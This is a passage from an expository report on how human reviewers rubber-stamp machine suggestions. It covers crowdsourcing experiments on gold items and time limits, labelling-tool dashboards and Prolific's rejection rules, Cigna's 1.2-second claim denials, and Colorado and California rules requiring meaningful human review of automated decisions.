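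A ceiling on the acceptance rate can lead annotators to reject suggestions arbitrarily. If a manager flags anyone who accepts more than 95% of suggestions from a machine that is right 98% of the time, an annotator who does perfect work accepts 98 in 100 and has to reject three correct ones to avoid the flag. An annotator who reads nothing can avoid it by rejecting five at random. Neither has a reason to look harder for errors, and random rejection leaves the data worse than accepting everything. If the software allows it, an annotator could also click "Incorrect" and then retype the suggested value. This doesn't harm the dataset, but it makes the recorded acceptance rate too low, so an auditor should count a retyped suggestion as an acceptance.

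If each table has to stay open for at least 20 seconds, someone who accepts suggestions unread can answer email until the time is up. The minimum most hurts annotators who check properly and fast. An expert who checks a table in 10 seconds and earns 5 cents for it makes $18 an hour, but only $9 with the 20-second minimum.

Gold items are harder to pass without doing the work, because the annotator has to find the error. Annotators can save effort by checking only the items that look like tests, but they don't always do this when they have the chance. Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers told which items were probably gold spent longer on those and did not neglect the rest.

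### Workers who ignored a low pass mark

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people lower their effort to the pass mark. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether short descriptions of images, such as "the zebras have stripes", were right. This is fairly close to reviewing machine suggestions, since workers confirm or reject a proposed answer for each item.

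Each task had 58 descriptions, including three gold items. The wrong gold items were absurd, such as "A very tall sailboat" for a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker's rating was the share of the last 30 gold items they had judged correctly. If the rating fell below the pass mark, the software rejected the task and the worker lost the pay, unless they had judged all three gold items in that task correctly.

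The researchers assigned workers at random to a pass mark of 70% or 96%. Half of each group could see their own rating and the mark, while the others learned only whether each task had passed. In all, 1,134 workers completed at least one task. Their average ratings were:

| Pass mark | Mark and rating shown | Mark and rating hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. According to the model, workers who could see that 70% was enough should have made less effort. Someone who normally gets 94% right could click at random on a third of the descriptions and still average about 79%. The workers in this group evidently did not cut their effort this way, at least on the gold items.

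This is fairly strong evidence against the drift, but it has limits. The gold items were so easy that a worker could have become careless about subtle errors without losing any points. The stakes were also unusual, because a four-minute task paid about 40 cents, while a rejection stays on a worker's record and can shut them out of other jobs. Avoiding a rejection may therefore have been worth far more than the payment, and the model predicts a wider safety margin when workers have more to lose. The task was also open only to people with an approval rating of at least 95%, many of whom may have had careful habits that they didn't adjust for each new employer.

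The strict mark mainly led people to leave. Of the 267 workers who could see their rating and the 96% mark, 200 stopped after their rating fell below it. Many of them were probably good workers, because the median accuracy in a pilot study was 95.5%. But some would have stopped anyway, since fewer than one worker in ten was still working by the fiftieth task. Workers in this group completed about ten tasks on average, almost the same as in the other groups.

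Hata and colleagues also studied nine million annotations from earlier projects, some of which had lasted for months. Among people who did at least 100 tasks, accuracy hardly changed, going from 97.9% to 96.6% for those describing images. But about 7% of the people describing images kept writing similar phrases that would have suited almost any picture. The phrases passed the accuracy check because they were true. The model's logic fits better here, because these workers saved effort on variety, which nobody was scoring.

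### Open testing with feedback

Gold items are usually secret, and annotators often don't learn which ones they got wrong. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues instead tried "visible" gold items, which look like any other item until the worker submits an answer. The screen then shows the right answer next to the worker's own, with a score.

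Workers on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around the faces in 140 photographs, each with one to 14 faces. The researchers scored each face by dividing the area that the worker's box shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. Scores ranged from zero for a missed face to 100% for a perfect box. In the baseline condition, workers received 16 cents for a photograph with up to seven faces and 44 cents for one with more. Their accuracy fell as the number of faces rose, perhaps because crowded photographs took more work for the same pay or were more tiring.

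The researchers compared this baseline with several changes to the pay and the workflow, and with visible gold:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.7% | 183 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1% | 227 |
| Low base pay, with a bonus for each correct face | 59.5% | 243 |
| Up to three faces per task, marked from the answer key | 67.5% | 558 |
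| Up to three faces per task, marked by other workers | 71.7% | 614 |
| Several workers in turn, each adding up to three faces | 55.6% | 164 |
| Visible gold after every four ordinary photographs | 75.5% | 168 |
| Improved visible gold | 79.3% | 168 |

None of the changes to pay or workflow helped, and most made the boxes significantly less accurate. The researchers think the bonus failed because the base pay was only 4 cents and the rest wasn't guaranteed. When several people worked on the same photograph in turn, some may have declared it finished too early.

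Plain visible gold raised accuracy by about two points. Hettiachchi and colleagues then varied when the gold items appeared. Putting them all at the start gave about the same average accuracy as spacing them regularly, but accuracy declined over time instead of holding steady. A third schedule, which tested people often at first and then less and less, also kept accuracy steady, with 11 gold items per 100 tasks instead of 20. Offering a bonus for good results worked no better than warning people that poor results could exclude them from future tasks.

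The improved version combined the third schedule with several other changes. A banner showed each worker's running accuracy and quality tier, and workers earned bonuses for good results. A worker who failed a gold item got another one immediately. Three failures in a row led to a block if the worker's average was also below the minimum. Accuracy reached 79.3%, 5.6 points above the baseline.

That gain may come partly from a change in who did the work. Blocking removes the least accurate people, and many workers left the visible-gold conditions after a few tasks. The researchers welcomed these departures as a sign that the checks had put some people off. Each condition also had different workers, and the baseline came from only 24 people, few enough that two or three unusually good or bad workers can shift the average noticeably. The small gain from plain visible gold is therefore less certain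 than the larger gain from the improved version. Because the improved version changed several things at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

Showing annotators the gold answers also teaches them the task. Someone who sees the correct box learns how tightly to draw the next one, and may improve without trying any harder. In the emissions task, many people looked at the table but accepted a number that the definitions ruled out. Feedback would probably help them more than a warning would. If an annotator accepted 869, highlighting the 533 in the correct column would correct a misunderstanding and would also show a rubber-stamper that someone was checking. This extrapolates from workers who drew boxes without machine suggestions.

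The times in the table are another reason not to judge effort by time spent. Workers with improved visible gold took 15 seconds less per task than baseline workers and were more accurate. Workers on the bonus scheme took 60 seconds longer than baseline workers and did much worse.

### Waiting out the clock

Workers' own accounts directly support the prediction that minimum times lead to waiting. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and had about 150 usable responses. Asked about tasks with a minimum time, 41.5% said they spent the extra time on other things. The paper also quotes a forum post by someone who, after seeing a warning that "speeders" would lose their pay, "did that survey, made some lunch, checked my text messages then submitted".

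The figure shows that the practice is common, but not how common it is among people who rubber-stamp. Careful workers who finish early have the same reason to wait. Some respondents may not have admitted to it, even though the survey was anonymous. All respondents were in the United States, and because they were the first to take up the task, they may be quicker or more active than most workers.

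Padding, or waiting before submitting, hides unread acceptances, as any idle time does. Careful annotators pad too, so a cluster of times just above an announced minimum doesn't identify the rubber-stampers, but it does show that the minimum is affecting the log. If the share of times between 20 and 22 seconds rises from 5% to 25% after a manager announces a 20-second minimum (invented figures), many annotators are probably waiting for the minimum to pass. The times from before the announcement are then a better record of how long the work takes.

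Upper time limits also cause problems. One worker in the survey described putting a lot of effort into a task and then being unable to submit it because the time had run out. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work because of its timing unless the time is humanly impossible. That standard would still allow rejecting the work of the student who labelled tweets in under a second, but not that of the expert who checks a short table in 7 seconds.

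### What workers think of the checks

Interviews suggest that many annotators care about being good at the job, whereas the economic model assumes that they care only about money and effort. *Addressing labour exploitation in the data science pipeline* (Bates, Gerakopoulou and Checco, 2023) reports interviews with 20 crowdworkers in the United States. Eleven of them depended on the income, and 15 complained of low and falling pay. Some reported earning $2 or $3 an hour.

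The interviewers asked workers about a proposed browser tool that would warn them when an item was probably a gold question. Only four were largely positive, even though some of the interviewees had lost pay over gold questions that they found easy to miss. Nine had mixed feelings and seven were largely negative.

Some of the critics called the tool cheating. Others worried about data quality, or thought employers would respond by making the checks harder or taking their work elsewhere. One worker enjoyed spotting the test questions and didn't want to lose the challenge. Even some of those who depended on the income considered the checks fair. A worker who liked the idea said a warning would prompt them to "pay a little bit more attention", which suggests they weren't looking for items to skip.

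These answers probably make the workers look somewhat more cooperative than they are. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that they paid people through Mechanical Turk after the interview and had access to their worker IDs, so someone who routinely evaded checks had good reason not to mention it. Most participants also came from online forums and a mutual-help group, where a reputation for honest work matters. Still, the interviews fit the behaviour of the workers who kept their accuracy near 94% when 70% would have been enough.

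Workers' statements about pay are harder to reconcile with the experiments. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 73.0% said that a bonus would make them try harder, yet the bonuses in the emissions and face-marking experiments didn't improve the work. Trust may be part of the explanation. Some respondents said that a bonus motivates them only if the employer has a good reputation, because employers can delay bonuses or withhold them. Very high pay can also backfire because, as one worker explained, it makes people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them.

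### What a false flag costs

On Mechanical Turk, an employer who rejects a task keeps the money, and the rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate. In the same survey, 22.4% of respondents said they had unfairly lost pay on a task for answering too fast. The complaint is plausible because fixed time limits often flag people who are fast but careful, though some of these workers may have been careless, and employers can't easily verify such reports.

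Rejections can hurt workers more by lowering their approval rates than through the lost pay, because many employers accept only workers with high approval rates. Suppose a worker has 2,500 approved tasks and no rejections, and a badly chosen time limit leads to the rejection of 50 more tasks. The worker's approval rate falls to 98.0%. To qualify again for jobs that require 99%, the worker needs another 2,450 approvals in a row, which is about 41 hours of work at a minute per task. The requirement also penalises inexperience as well as poor work, since a newcomer with 100 tasks falls below 99% after two rejections.

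Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, estimated that workers spend about two and a quarter months of full-time effort on poorly paid tasks to build a record good enough to qualify for better-paid ones. The estimate is approximate because it comes from workers' discussions and guidance for researchers rather than payment records, but it helps explain why workers are so afraid of rejection.

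That fear also affects which jobs people take. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that some workers may avoid multi-session studies because a rejection after any session could damage their completion rate and measured performance. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 36.2% said an employer's own approval rate influences whether they start a task. A project that flags people too readily may therefore lose careful annotators it never flagged, because they have heard about the rejections.

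A careful annotator who stays after being warned for accepting too many suggestions may start rejecting a few correct ones each day. The acceptance rate then falls, and the manager concludes that the warning worked. The manager would need trusted labels to see that the overcorrection rate had risen while the undercorrection rate had stayed the same. How often annotators do this is unknown, but a manager can check for it by comparing some of a person's rejections from before and after a warning.

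### Secret or announced monitoring

Annotators who don't know about a time limit or an acceptance limit have no reason to wait or to reject suggestions at random, so secret monitoring gives a better record of how they work. The secret may not last, however, because workers share information on forums, and a few rejections for speed are enough to reveal that a limit exists. Secret monitoring also can't motivate annotators to make more effort, since they don't know they are being checked.

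In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, showing workers the pass mark and their own rating had no significant effect on accuracy, although the usual worry is that people will aim for an announced mark. The experiment on visible gold items is more encouraging, because open testing was associated with better work. But it had no condition with hidden gold items and the same consequences, so it can't show whether openness improved the work or whether any regular testing with bonuses and blocking would have done so.

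Openness also lets workers challenge the answer key. An annotator who fails a hidden gold item because the key is wrong may lose pay without learning why. If the screen shows the key's answer, the annotator can report the mistake and the manager can withdraw the item before it harms anyone else. This requires an easy way to report faulty items, which Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend but had not built.

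Showing annotators the answers to gold items reveals which items are gold, so a project that does this needs a steady supply of new ones. A compromise is to tell annotators in advance that gold items exist, how often they appear, what the pass mark is and what happens to people who fail, but to reveal which items are gold only afterwards. Annotators then know what the manager expects, but can reliably meet the standard only by checking every item.

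Annotators can satisfy time and acceptance limits without checking anything, so the manager can use these figures, like peer scores, only to choose whose work an expert should re-read. Careful annotators then have little reason to distort the figures, provided they know that the figures alone will never reduce their pay. A rubber-stamper may still wait, say, 20 seconds before each click to avoid a review, but this won't reliably work if the manager also chooses some people for review at random.

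## Records from working labelling and review systems

Companies record how people handle machine suggestions to help with tasks such as paying contractors and meeting deadlines. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they rarely include the right answers.

### What the dashboards calculate

HumanSignal, the company behind Label Studio, gives managers a page of figures for each annotator. According to its *Member performance dashboard*, these include the number of items submitted and skipped, the total, average and median time, and a "performance score" based on how reviewers handled the person's work. Each acceptance counts as 1 and each rejection as 0. If a reviewer corrects an annotation and then accepts it, that counts as the agreement between the two versions. The score is the average of these actions, so an annotation that a reviewer rejects twice and then accepts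 gives 33%.

The performance score can hide rubber-stamping when each item has several parts. Suppose the machine is right on 90% of items, the reviewer corrects every remaining error, and an annotator accepts everything unread. On the emissions screen, a wrong number scores zero, so the annotator scores 90%. On a form with five fields, where each of the machine's errors affects only one field, a corrected form still agrees with the original on four fields out of five, so the same annotator scores 98%. A colleague who catches eight errors in ten scores 99.6%. If the reviewer also accepts everything unread, everyone scores 100%. A manager can look for reviewers who do this, because the dashboard shows how often each reviewer accepts, corrects and rejects work, and how long reviews take.

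The recorded time runs from opening an item to submitting it. It includes idle time and combines time from all sessions, but excludes skipped items. An annotator who reads the hard items and then skips them will therefore seem faster than one who finishes them. A manager can also export a timeline of when the annotator began and submitted each annotation.

HumanSignal suggests using the dashboard to find the people who finish tasks fastest and assign them to projects with tight deadlines. Without a quality check, this would send urgent work to rubber-stampers first, because they spend the least time on each task.

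Other HumanSignal pages describe figures that are more useful for detecting rubber-stamping. HumanSignal's *Annotation agreement and how it is calculated* says that managers can compare an annotator's work with the model's predictions and with ground-truth labels. A manager could use both comparisons to find the items the model got wrong and count how often the annotator's label matches the wrong prediction, which gives the undercorrection rate. Overall agreement with the model, like the acceptance rate, counts right and wrong suggestions together. HumanSignal's *Dashboards* says that many of the figures link to the items behind them, so a manager who doubts an annotator's figures can read the work itself. Annotators generally can't see these project dashboards, but they can see their own work history.

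Encord, another labelling company, counts the labels each person edits and deletes and calculates the average time per label. It also shows a rejection rate, but this appears to measure how often reviewers reject the annotator's work, so a high rate is a bad sign. An annotator who rejects many of the machine's suggestions, however, may be doing well.

### Limits and penalties

Few of these figures come with a cut-off, but HumanSignal provides sample code that managers can adapt, including a rule that warns an annotator who submits 20 annotations in less than 10 minutes, an average of under 30 seconds each. The typical annotator in the earlier timing example needed 16 seconds for a short emissions table, so a batch of short tables would trigger the warning even if the annotator checked every one.

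Another HumanSignal sample rule warns an annotator whose own answers are too similar to one another. It would catch someone who enters the same value every time, but not someone who copies a good model's suggestions. Managers can also pause an annotator, who then sees a message and can't continue until a manager lifts the pause.

Prolific, the website that supplied participants for the emissions experiment, has stricter rules because a rejection there costs a worker money. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* sets out when a researcher may refuse to pay. Here are its main limits, with two examples from labelling tools:

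| Platform | Signal | Limit | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label Studio, sample rule | Submissions over a period | 20 in under 10 minutes | Warning |
| Potato, optional setting | Time on an attention check | Under 3 seconds | The check counts as failed |
| Prolific | Time for the whole study | 3 standard deviations below the mean | The researcher may reject the work |
| Prolific | Failed attention checks | One in a study under 5 minutes, at least two in a longer one | The researcher may reject the work |

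Prolific's speed limit, like the rule of two standard deviations described earlier, may flag nobody if researchers apply it to raw times. Even a limit above zero can be lenient. Suppose a study takes nine minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes, so the limit is three minutes. Someone who spends 55 seconds checking each of five tables and accepts another five after 2 seconds each takes almost five minutes and passes.

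The researcher can't reject this person for the five fast tables either, because Prolific doesn't allow rejections for spending too little time on a particular page. CloudResearch, which also recruits research participants, advises instead that spending a few seconds on a page that required reading can be grounds for rejection, although researchers should judge speed only together with other measures of quality. Time on single items is more useful for finding people who rubber-stamp part of their work. But researchers often can't tell how long an item should take, so Prolific's rule protects fast, careful workers from being wrongly rejected when they can't easily prove that they were careful.

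Prolific also forbids rejecting people because their accuracy fell below an arbitrary threshold. This rule probably covers a low score on planted errors, unless those items also meet Prolific's rules for attention checks. The researcher can leave the person's answers out of the analysis but still has to pay for them. This is a sensible way to treat weak evidence, because a worker who is wrongly suspected still gets paid and the project loses only some data.

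A rejection can affect workers beyond the lost payment, because Prolific removes people who collect too many. According to Prolific's page for workers, *Why was my submission rejected?*, they can ask the researcher to reconsider and then appeal to Prolific, which overturns rejections it finds incorrect. This page describes the speed limit as "unrealistically below the median", whereas the researchers' page uses the mean. The vaguer wording gives workers no exact time to wait before submitting, but it also makes it harder for a fast, careful worker to know whether they are at risk.

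### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer denies it for medical reasons. Cigna used a system called PXDX, which checked each test or procedure against a list of the illnesses the company accepted it for. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial, and doctors signed off on these denials in batches, according to former employees. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

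The number of denials makes it implausible that the doctors had read the files before the clock started, as some of the clinicians labelling hospital notes did. Such reading would have made the average misleading. One doctor's monthly scorecards showed about 121,000 denials in the two months, which would leave less than 10 seconds per claim even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off on 50 claims took 10 seconds, and other former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

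Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. When the reporters asked whether doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company called this description "incorrect" but repeatedly declined to give details. Automatic approvals wouldn't explain how a doctor could examine a denied claim in 1.2 seconds, though the system may well have approved many claims that way. The times, the counts and the former employees' accounts together are strong evidence that the doctors didn't examine most of these claims individually.

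The Cigna figures don't show how many denials were wrong, because nobody outside Cigna knew how accurate the software was. About 3,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong if it was right 99% of the time, and about 30,000 if it was right 90% of the time. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said it identified claims the company had a right to deny. According to former Cigna doctors, the scorecards counted denials, so they don't give an acceptance rate or show how often, if ever, a doctor overruled the software.

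Appeals are a poor guide to accuracy because so few patients make them. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Suppose patients appealed 15,000 of the 300,000 denials and won half of those appeals (the half is an invented figure). Then 7,500 denials, or 2.5%, would be known to be wrong. The other 285,000 would remain untested, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but many others pay because the bills are usually only a few hundred dollars.

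The records also don't justify treating each doctor as careless. Muney said that reviewing every denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors. Cigna had made signing in batches the normal way to work, so warning or replacing one doctor would have changed little.

### When managers ask for speed

Cigna also used time records to set targets for reviews that took longer. In a later article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum describe company dashboards from early 2022. The dashboards listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance and four and a half for hospital discharge decisions. One person interviewed recalled medical directors complaining that they couldn't do a good job in four minutes.

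When an employer sets a time target, short review times may show only that reviewers are meeting it. Suppose reviewers average ten minutes per file before a four-minute target is introduced and four minutes afterwards (invented figures). They may have removed wasted effort or stopped reading part of each file, and the log doesn't show which. An auditor therefore needs to know what targets were in force, so a labelling project should record them with its time logs.

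### Review logs as legal evidence

The 1.2-second figure later appeared in a lawsuit. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reported that two Cigna health plan members had sued in federal court in California, arguing that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. The software's accuracy matters less to this argument than it would to a labelling project. If the law requires someone to examine each claim, a company that skips the examination breaks the law even if every denial is correct. A time log can be good evidence that the company skipped it.

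Colorado has listed the evidence that can show a human review was genuine. Its law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision about a person in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026, and *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the parts that matter for hiring. If software scores, ranks or recommends a candidate and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, the result is presumed to have influenced the decision.

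The employer can challenge this presumption by showing that the person who decided:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and expertise to carry out the review.

Evidence that the employer made a decision "not consistent with" the output also counts. A hiring manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut the presumption, but one who studies work samples and interviews each candidate probably can, if there are records of the review.

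Managers, like labellers, can fake evidence of disagreement with the software by overruling it now and then, whether or not it is wrong. The other kinds of evidence are harder to fake, though an employer could still record a long review time or open a file that nobody reads.

An earlier proposal relied more on whether the decision matched the output. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, one of the two standards under consideration in August would have presumed influence when the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision matched it. Employers could have rebutted this by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. A match doesn't show that the output caused the decision, just as an acceptance rate doesn't measure reliance. But the proposed rebuttal was a good one, because comparing the first judgment with the final decision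 shows whether the person changed their mind after seeing the output. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on the employer having looked at the output.

People who receive an unfavourable decision can also ask for a human review of it. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require companies to keep records of each review, including the reviewer's identity and training, timestamps, the evidence available, and whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the output. The reviewer would also have to write down reasons that refer to the evidence in the case rather than the system's general logic. Labelling tools store most of the other information, but they rarely prompt annotators to explain why they accepted a suggestion. Explaining every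 item would take up much of the time that suggestions save, though a project could request reasons for a few random items.

Under the same draft, a full reversal of the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful". This is reasonable, but a review that confirms the decision can also be meaningful. In one of the draft's examples of a sufficient review, a reviewer checks why a system refused someone a store credit card, finds that the system worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was too low, and confirms the refusal.

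These rules may not produce any cases for some time. Staney notes that they aren't yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that companies have 60 days to fix a violation. A court order has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

Genuine review matters even more under California's rules, which take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules apply only to systems that make significant decisions without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company whose staff only click "approve" would therefore fall under the rules, but it might not if they really reviewed the output. This gives companies a reason to keep good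 records of their reviews, but also to make the reviews look more thorough than they are.

### What logs leave open

A high approval rate is hard to interpret without a measured error rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of the permission requests they see, and that testers in a separate study stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous requests. If nearly all ordinary requests are safe, careful users would also approve about 97% of them, so only the second figure is direct evidence that people miss dangerous ones. However, the testers and the ordinary users were different people doing different work, so the testers' figure is only a rough guide to how many dangerous requests ordinary users miss.

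An organisation that has not planted errors can measure accuracy by having experts re-examine a random sample of decisions. If outside doctors had read the files behind 400 of Cigna's 300,000 denials and found 10% of them wrong, the margin of error would have been about three percentage points. Former executives said processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, and at $300 each, reviewing the sample would have cost $120,000.

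Such a sample would show how many denials were wrong, but not how many of them the company's doctors would have corrected if they had read the files. To find that out, Cigna would have needed its own doctors to fully review a random share of the claims, and would then have had to compare the results. Reading the files might not have been enough to correct the errors. One patient, himself a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial, saying the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor later read the same records and found that the test had been necessary.
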